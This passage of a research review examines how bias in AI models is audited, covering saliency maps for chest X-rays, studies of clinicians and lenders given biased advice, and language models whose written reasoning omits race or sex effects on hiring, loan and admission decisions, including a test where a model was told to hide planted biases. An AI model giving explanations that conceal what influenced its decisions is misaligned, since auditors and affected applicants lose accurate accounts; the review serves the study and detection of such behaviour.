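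The second difficulty is that signs of race and signs of disease share the same pixels. A map that marks the lungs looks reassuring whether the model uses only signs of disease there or signs of race as well, just as the maps did for the model that recognised cats and dogs by colour. Some of the information about race may have no location. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a study that identified race from a chest X-ray's brightness histogram, which counts the pixels at each level of brightness and discards their positions.

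Some medical researchers still expect saliency maps to reveal this kind of bias. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, recommends Grad-CAM for checking whether a model's attention differs systematically between demographic groups. The review discusses photographs of the face and neck, where relevant features such as the jawline have specific locations. The check could reveal a model that uses different areas for different groups, but it would miss one that detects race from the same area in everyone.

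### Whether diagnostic models use race

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race. Their results prove that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. They acknowledge that their work "did not establish new disparities", but also say that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. They base this conclusion on their own results combined with earlier reports of unequal error rates. This evidence does not prove it, because error rates can differ for other reasons.

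To check whether a diagnostic network retains information about race, researchers freeze the network and train a small second model to predict race from its internal features. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) applied this method to a chest X-ray model and obtained AUCs of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found demographic information in models for chest X-rays, eye photographs and skin images.

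A network may retain information that has no effect on its diagnosis, just as a lender's database can contain an entry for sex that the scoring formula doesn't use. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was still unclear how to tell whether a model uses such information. Sutariya and Petersen reported that their diagnostic models retained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. Learning to diagnose disease had therefore added little or no information about race.

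Sutariya and Petersen's model retained less information about race than the one in *From Detection to Mitigation*, with an AUC of 0.64 for race. They used only frontal X-rays, included one per patient, and varied the images during training. Earlier research had linked all three choices to less bias. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs made no difference on X-rays from the same hospital. On X-rays from another hospital, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC further, to 0.57, which means some information about race remained, but it made diagnosis clearly worse.

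A better test changes how much information the model has and measures what happens to its errors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examines whether a model's unfairness rises and falls with how strongly it encodes the protected attribute. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, went further and erased the information. They took image features from existing networks, removed what a linear model could read about sex, race and age, and trained small diagnostic models on the result. They then compared how often the models called patients with disease healthy. The table shows the gap between each group and the largest group, in percentage points:

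| Group and source of the image features | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, BiomedCLIP | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| Under 40, RAD-DINO | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Black patients, BiomedCLIP | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Black patients, RAD-DINO | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The reductions for younger patients were statistically significant, so information related to age contributed to the models' unequal errors. That information may have included signs of disease that vary with age, since erasing it also made diagnosis slightly less accurate. The result for race is inconclusive, because the larger reduction for Black patients had a confidence interval that included zero and the smaller one was only one point.

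The results for sex suggest that retained information alone is not evidence of bias. A linear model could predict sex almost perfectly from the RAD-DINO features, but the gap between men and women was near zero before and after erasure. A non-linear model could still predict sex after erasure with an AUC of 0.994, so the erasure was incomplete.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) measured differences in errors on a larger scale. The researchers combined nine existing image networks with 13 chest X-ray findings to make 117 diagnostic models, and tested them in two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. Within each hospital, no model's AUC for diagnosis differed significantly between racial groups. But when all groups shared the same cut-off, false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 models in one hospital, with a median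 difference of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 models in the other, with a median difference of 6.

The lender's penalty would produce the same pattern, because it moves some women below the cut-off without changing how women rank against one another. In the X-ray models, the groups' scores could also differ for medical reasons or because of how the hospital took the images, so the pattern does not show that the models penalised anyone for race. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in an image network with random weights, so the pattern can appear even if a network has learned nothing about race.

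Researchers have shown that diagnostic models often retain information about race and make different errors for different racial groups, but they have not yet shown that retaining this information causes the differences in errors. They made both findings by comparing outputs, probing internal features and erasing information, with little help from saliency maps of individual patients.

### Clinicians who received biased advice

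An audit can fail because the map omits a feature, because the viewer does not recognise what a marked area means, or because the viewer recognises the problem and follows the model anyway. A more complete map corrects only the first of these failures.

In a randomised survey published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether saliency maps protect clinicians from biased AI advice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration had called for medical AI to be transparent enough for clinicians to review its reasoning, in the hope that they would catch its mistakes.

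The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each participant was due to see two cases without AI, three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely for any patient aged 80 or over. The AI advice included predictions and maps laid over the chest X-rays for 226 participants, and only predictions for the other 231.

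Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of advice, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Advice | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have been useless, or they may have prevented more than half of the harm. They did not prevent all of it, since clinicians were still clearly less accurate with the biased models and maps than without AI.

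In the example that the University of Michigan published, the saliency map showed signs of the model's bias. The model had learned to predict age, and the map marked the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of old age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. We can't tell from their diagnoses alone whether they overlooked the marks, failed to connect bone with age, or noticed the problem and trusted the model anyway.

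Recognising the connection would be even harder for race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* asked three radiologists with more than ten years' experience to judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, and found that a model's internal features revealed more about these traits than the radiologists could see. People who cannot see race in an X-ray are unlikely to realise that a marked area reveals it. The biased models in Jabbour's survey also relied heavily on features such as age, so the survey was an easier test than an audit for a minor feature would be.

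### A protected feature and its proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured both what people noticed and what they decided. They asked 350 people recruited online to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that was biased against women. The applicants' profiles included gender in one version of the study and university in the other, where the model penalised women's colleges. The loan data were real, but the researchers added the genders and universities.

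Each participant first judged ten applicants, five women and five men, without being told to look for unfairness. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart showing how much each feature, including the applicant's gender or university, had raised or lowered the prediction.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model favoured men. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were women's colleges. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the average effects of adding the charts, and of giving this information to people who already had the charts. The fairness rating runs from 1 to 5, and the last column shows the change in the ratio of women's approval rate to men's.

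| Change | Rating of the model's fairness | Approval of women (points) | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts added, gender shown | −0.89 | −13 | −0.13 |
| Charts added, university shown | +0.11 (not significant) | −7 | −0.10 |
| Told of the bias, university shown | −0.43 | +7 | +0.10 |
| Told of the bias and the women's colleges | −0.66 | +10 | +0.16 |

People noticed the bias when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed a women's college, even though the chart displayed the penalty. Some thought the penalty reflected the college's quality and wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good one. A faithful explanation that marks a proxy can therefore fail to reveal bias because the reader does not know what the proxy stands for.

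The charts made decisions less fair in both versions. People who saw gender in the chart were more likely to call the model unfair, but on average they approved fewer women than people without charts did. Many wrote that they had tried to ignore gender. Others accepted the model's judgement even after learning of the bias, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Since the results are group averages, the people who noticed the bias may not be the ones who followed it. Overall, participants still made fairer decisions than the model alone.

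Telling people which universities were women's colleges helped them recognise the bias. It also made the decisions of participants with charts fairer, but lowered their accuracy by one or two percentage points. People without charts also rated the model as less fair once they knew, but the fairness of their decisions did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants lacked the information they needed to overrule individual predictions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because no group judged the second ten applicants without being told.

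The information helped mostly by undoing the harm from the charts. People who had both the charts and the full information did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for recognising indirect bias, but not for making decisions fairer.

This study tested lending decisions, not an audit. An auditor might examine the universities more carefully, and could stop a lender from using the model instead of correcting it one applicant at a time. Noticing the bias matters more to an auditor than the approval rates do. But the proxy result is discouraging for auditors too, because they also need to recognise what a feature stands for.

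### When people and software read the same scores

Wang and colleagues, whose software found biased predictions from the attributions of identity words, also tried the explanations on people. Six annotators read comments that mentioned race, 48 in all, and saw explanations of a language model's decision about whether each was toxic. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the decision seemed to depend on racial bias. Wang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between these ratings and the unfairness measured by their counterfactual test:

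| Explanation method | Correlation of ratings with unfairness | How easy to interpret (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, average | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Some attributions can help people find biased decisions. The two versions of occlusion differ only in whether the scores have plus or minus signs, and the annotators did better without them. Four of the six annotators said that unsigned explanations helped them more.

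The annotators found the L2 version of gradient times input easiest to interpret, but it was one of the least useful. In the main experiments, where software read the scores, this method's scores for identity words had a correlation with unfairness of 0.49 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, the two models also used in the human study. This suggests that the annotators missed information about the bias that the scores contained. It is also a reason not to choose an explanation method by asking people which one they find clearest.

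These numbers are rough. If each comment counts once, a correlation of 0.43 from 48 comments has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.64, which overlaps widely with the interval for 0.12. The annotators also did not rate bias before they saw an explanation. Some of the correlation may come from the comments themselves, because people can often guess which ones a biased model would treat unfairly.

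### Finding the step that failed

Researchers can separate the three failures by recording the feature's measured effect on the output, its score in the map, what the viewer reports seeing and what the viewer then does. If a feature has a real effect but a score near zero, that suggests a problem with the explanation method. If the score is clear but the feature is hard to see in the picture, that suggests a problem with the display. If the feature is easy to see, researchers can ask a question such as "Which features might have led to bias?" to find out whether the viewer recognised it, and check the viewer's decision to find out whether they acted on it.

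Each step limits what the others can achieve. Suppose the map shows the biased feature in 60% of cases, the viewer recognises it in half of those, and then acts on it 70% of the time. The process then works in 21% of cases. If the map always showed the feature, this would rise to 35%. If viewers instead recognised the feature every time the present map showed it, for instance because known proxies were labelled, it would rise to 42%.

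## What language models leave out of their written explanations

A saliency map gives every feature a score, so an auditor with the raw numbers can find a feature that is not visible in the picture. When a language model explains a decision in writing, the explanation has no such scores. If it does not mention an applicant's sex, the auditor cannot tell from the text whether sex had no effect or had an effect that the model left out.

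A language model generates its explanation word by word, like any other text. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, but so can anything in the prompt that the reasoning doesn't mention.

### When a written explanation is complete

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call a written explanation complete if the factors it leaves out have no effect on the answer. Testers can only detect effects large enough to measure, so in practice an explanation counts as complete if it mentions every factor that a counterfactual test shows to change the answer.

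In an experiment by Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26%. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender, so a written explanation can leave out a strong factor as well as a weak one.

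A tester can collect many answers and measure how often the explanations mention a factor. This rate is the closest equivalent to an attribution, but it does not measure how much the factor affects the answers. A model could mention age in 62% of its explanations whether age changed 2% of its answers or 40%.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a mention. "She has ten years' experience" reveals the applicant's sex but does not give it as a reason. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which Claude models mention a conflict of interest in their reasoning but do not acknowledge that it influenced the answer.

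Written reasons can also be false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small language models to choose among possible answers to quiz questions and to name a fact missing from a rejected answer. When the models named a specific fact, the rejected answer actually contained it about a third of the time.

### Hiring decisions that depended on race and sex

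In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, such as the name. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups almost disappeared. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

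An auditor who read only the models' reasoning would have missed this gap of 10 or 11 points. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and none of it acknowledged either factor. If those cases are representative, the true rate of acknowledgement is probably below 5%.

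### A search for factors that the reasoning does not mention

Karvonen and Marks chose race and sex in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice. Their software works in five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might sway a biased decision-maker, such as gender or tone of writing. It does not see the tested model's answers.
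2. A language model writes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less. Another checks whether anything else has changed. This check removed 235 of 556 factors. For example, the longer résumés also contained more achievements.
3. The tested model judges the original applications. If more than 30% of its answers cite the factor as a reason, the software drops the factor.
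4. The tested model judges both versions of each application, and the software counts the pairs that get different decisions.
5. A language model checks whether the reasoning in those pairs cites the factor. The software drops the factor if more than 30% of them do. Otherwise it reports the factor if the effect is statistically significant.

A single pair with different decisions proves little because a model's answers can vary by chance, so the software compares the number of changes in each direction. Suppose that among 1,300 résumés, a model interviews only the female version of 85 candidates and only the male version of 45. The effect is 40 out of 1,300, or 3.1 percentage points. If sex had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The software requires evidence this strong because it tests many factors at once. With 50 factors, the threshold is one in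 1,000.

To test the software, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases by instructing one model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The software found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, and got the direction right for all 34. It correctly dropped all 40 biases that they had told the model to state openly.

### Unmentioned factors in hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on three kinds of decision. The table shows how many models had unmentioned effects of sex and of race or ethnicity, and the range of all the unmentioned effects in percentage points:

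| Task | Applications | Models favouring women | Models favouring minority applicants | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 to 6.0 |

In hiring, the effects of race favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. Race, sex or both influenced each of the seven models' decisions without being mentioned in their explanations, and none of these effects favoured men or white applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected earlier biases, but say they have no direct evidence for this. The search also found factors that few auditors would have listed, such as a formal writing tone, which led two models to approve more loans.

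The hiring effects of about 3 to 5 points are smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Arcuschin and colleagues cite from Karvonen and Marks, partly because some of the models in the earlier study answered yes or no without reasoning first. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, asking for reasoning removed the gap, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

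Arcuschin and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds because their strict test discards borderline effects. This is a good reason to think they missed some factors, but not that they underestimated the ones they found, since a borderline effect is more likely to pass when chance has enlarged it. When they rewrote the résumés three times for one model, four flagged factors involving race, sex or Spanish changed the model's interview rate by 0.2 to 2.6 points, while five unflagged factors, such as willingness to relocate, changed it by 0.9 to 3.1 points. For that model at least, the effects are close to the limit of what the test can distinguish.

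The stated reasons were often facts that appeared in both versions of an application. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. The model rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, citing the income as a possible sign of fraud, but approved him when it described him as African American, citing the same figure as a "strong income level". Across 1,490 such pairs, approval was 6.0 points higher for minority applicants, and the model's reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases checked. Income may well have mattered to both decisions, but the explanations left out that ethnicity could change how the model judged it.

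Models did mention some factors with larger effects. Living near the job raised one interview rate by 20 percentage points, and the model cited it in every case where the decision changed. Better English raised another by 21.5 points, and 79% of the responses cited it. Saliency maps similarly leave out weaker features, but effect size may not be why the models mentioned these factors. Location and language can be acceptable reasons for a hiring decision, while developers try to train models not to discriminate by race or sex. A model might leave out race even if its effect were large, as GPT-3.5 left out gender.

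### Models that mention race more openly

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race far more often than the other models. It cited an applicant's perceived minority status in 67.5% of its answers to the original university applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It sometimes inferred an applicant's ethnicity from their surname and counted that ethnicity as a contribution to diversity.

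This openness does not show that Grok's explanations were more complete, because the software dropped minority status before testing whether it affected Grok's decisions. When explaining loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The software can count such a remark as a mention, but if the background did affect the decision, the remark is false and would mislead an auditor more than not mentioning the background at all.

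Of the 30 factors that at least one other model left unmentioned, the software reported only three for Grok. It dropped 10 because Grok mentioned them and 17 because their effects were not significant. Most of the difference therefore came from non-significant effects rather than from Grok mentioning more factors.

Training a model to reason at length did not clearly make its explanations more complete either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base model, only one of which had this training. In each model, they found three factors that affected loan decisions but went unmentioned in the explanations.

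### Explanations that help to predict a model's answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They did not look for omissions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

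In six of the datasets, each test used two real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. The tested model answered a question about the first record and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would say about the second. They made one prediction knowing only the first answer and another after also reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

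$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to about 82%, which removed 35% of the errors. Across the 18 models, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained useful information about every model, but even the best left most of the errors uncorrected.

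Much of this gain did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues grouped the models into five families, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and replaced each model's explanations with ones by models from other families that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they seem to contain a little information that a model from another family cannot supply.

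An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The term is slightly too strong, because the predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car would kill four men or four women. It let the car continue towards the men, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

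In the income data, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in race, sex or age. A difference in education raised the risk by at least 40%, and a difference in occupation by at least 25%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the models' difficulty in explaining task-relevant features, not from attempts to hide social bias.

### How an explanation can be useful and still omit sex

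An explanation can score well on helping people predict a model's decisions while omitting a protected attribute that has a small effect. Suppose a language model decides loan applications, and changing the applicant's sex reverses 4% of its decisions. Someone who trusts an explanation that omits sex will always predict the same decision for a man and a woman with the same record, and will be right 96% of the time. Suppose that without the explanation, the person would predict a reversal in a randomly chosen fifth of cases and be right about 78% of the time. The explanation then provides 82% of the possible improvement in accuracy, even though it omits the effect of sex that an auditor is looking for.

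In the experiments, when the tested model's answer had stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. The explanations helped partly by indicating that most differences did not matter. This is usually true of a difference in sex, and the exceptions barely lower the average.

The neutral result for race, sex and age is also narrower than it might seem. Every pair of people differed in at least one feature, so pairs of the same sex had to differ in something else. A ratio of 1.0 means that explanations failed about as often when sex differed as when it did not. It is little evidence of how often they mentioned sex when it changed the answer. Predicting someone's income from census data also differs from deciding whether to hire them. A model may be more willing to say that men earned more in 1994 than to say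 that it prefers a candidate because she is a woman.

Arcuschin and colleagues' results for QwQ-32B, the reasoning model in their loan comparison, show how both findings can be true of one model. They counted 99 factors with a significant effect on its decisions, and 96 of these appeared in its written reasoning often enough for the software to drop them. The other three, which its reasoning omitted, all concerned sex or race, the factors that matter most in a bias audit.

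The scores Mayne and colleagues measured were also much lower on questions about social and moral judgements. The average gain was 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on the diabetes data. On a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, the two models they tested gained 3% and 9%.

### Later tests and a possible remedy

Later studies from 2026 also found omissions. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) examined 257 chains of thought and found that biased answers often came without an explicit statement of gender bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used models that researchers had deliberately made biased. When these models chose the biased answer, their reasoning used race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in 9%. Auditors were most successful at finding the race bias, followed by gender and then age. The biases seem to have involved different kinds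 of question, so the results do not show that models are generally more likely to reveal a race bias than an age bias.

Luo and colleagues tested models from the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, though not the strongest models of late 2026. On a sample of 100 questions about social stereotypes, they compared each factor's effect on the answer with how often the explanations cited it. The correlation was between 0.62 and 0.78, so the explanations generally cited stronger influences more often. But for Qwen3.5-27B, 12 factors had much more influence than their citation rate suggested.

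One remedy changes the decision to fit the explanation. A second language model lists the factors in the question, deletes those that the first model did not cite as reasons, and asks the first model the shortened question. For example, if the first model did not cite gender, the new question does not state the candidates' gender. This reduced the number of hidden factors from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, but did not reduce it for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different factors each time it answered.

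Luo and colleagues' method can still leave proxies for race in the question. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges. If an explanation presents the college as a qualification, the method would not remove it, and the model could still infer race from it.

Developers also use language models to turn attributions into text, which can omit both what the attributions leave out and what the language model leaves out. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three features with the largest SHAP values for each rejected applicant and asked for a plain-language explanation. Their credit model used 17 features, so the ranking given to the language models left out 14.

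None of the models that made these decisions used protected attributes, but the language models explaining the decisions treated groups differently when the prompt disclosed those attributes. They gave less explanation to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described their cases more negatively. Withholding the attributes from the prompt mostly removed these differences. This does not work when the decision model uses a protected attribute such as sex, because a complete explanation then has to mention it.
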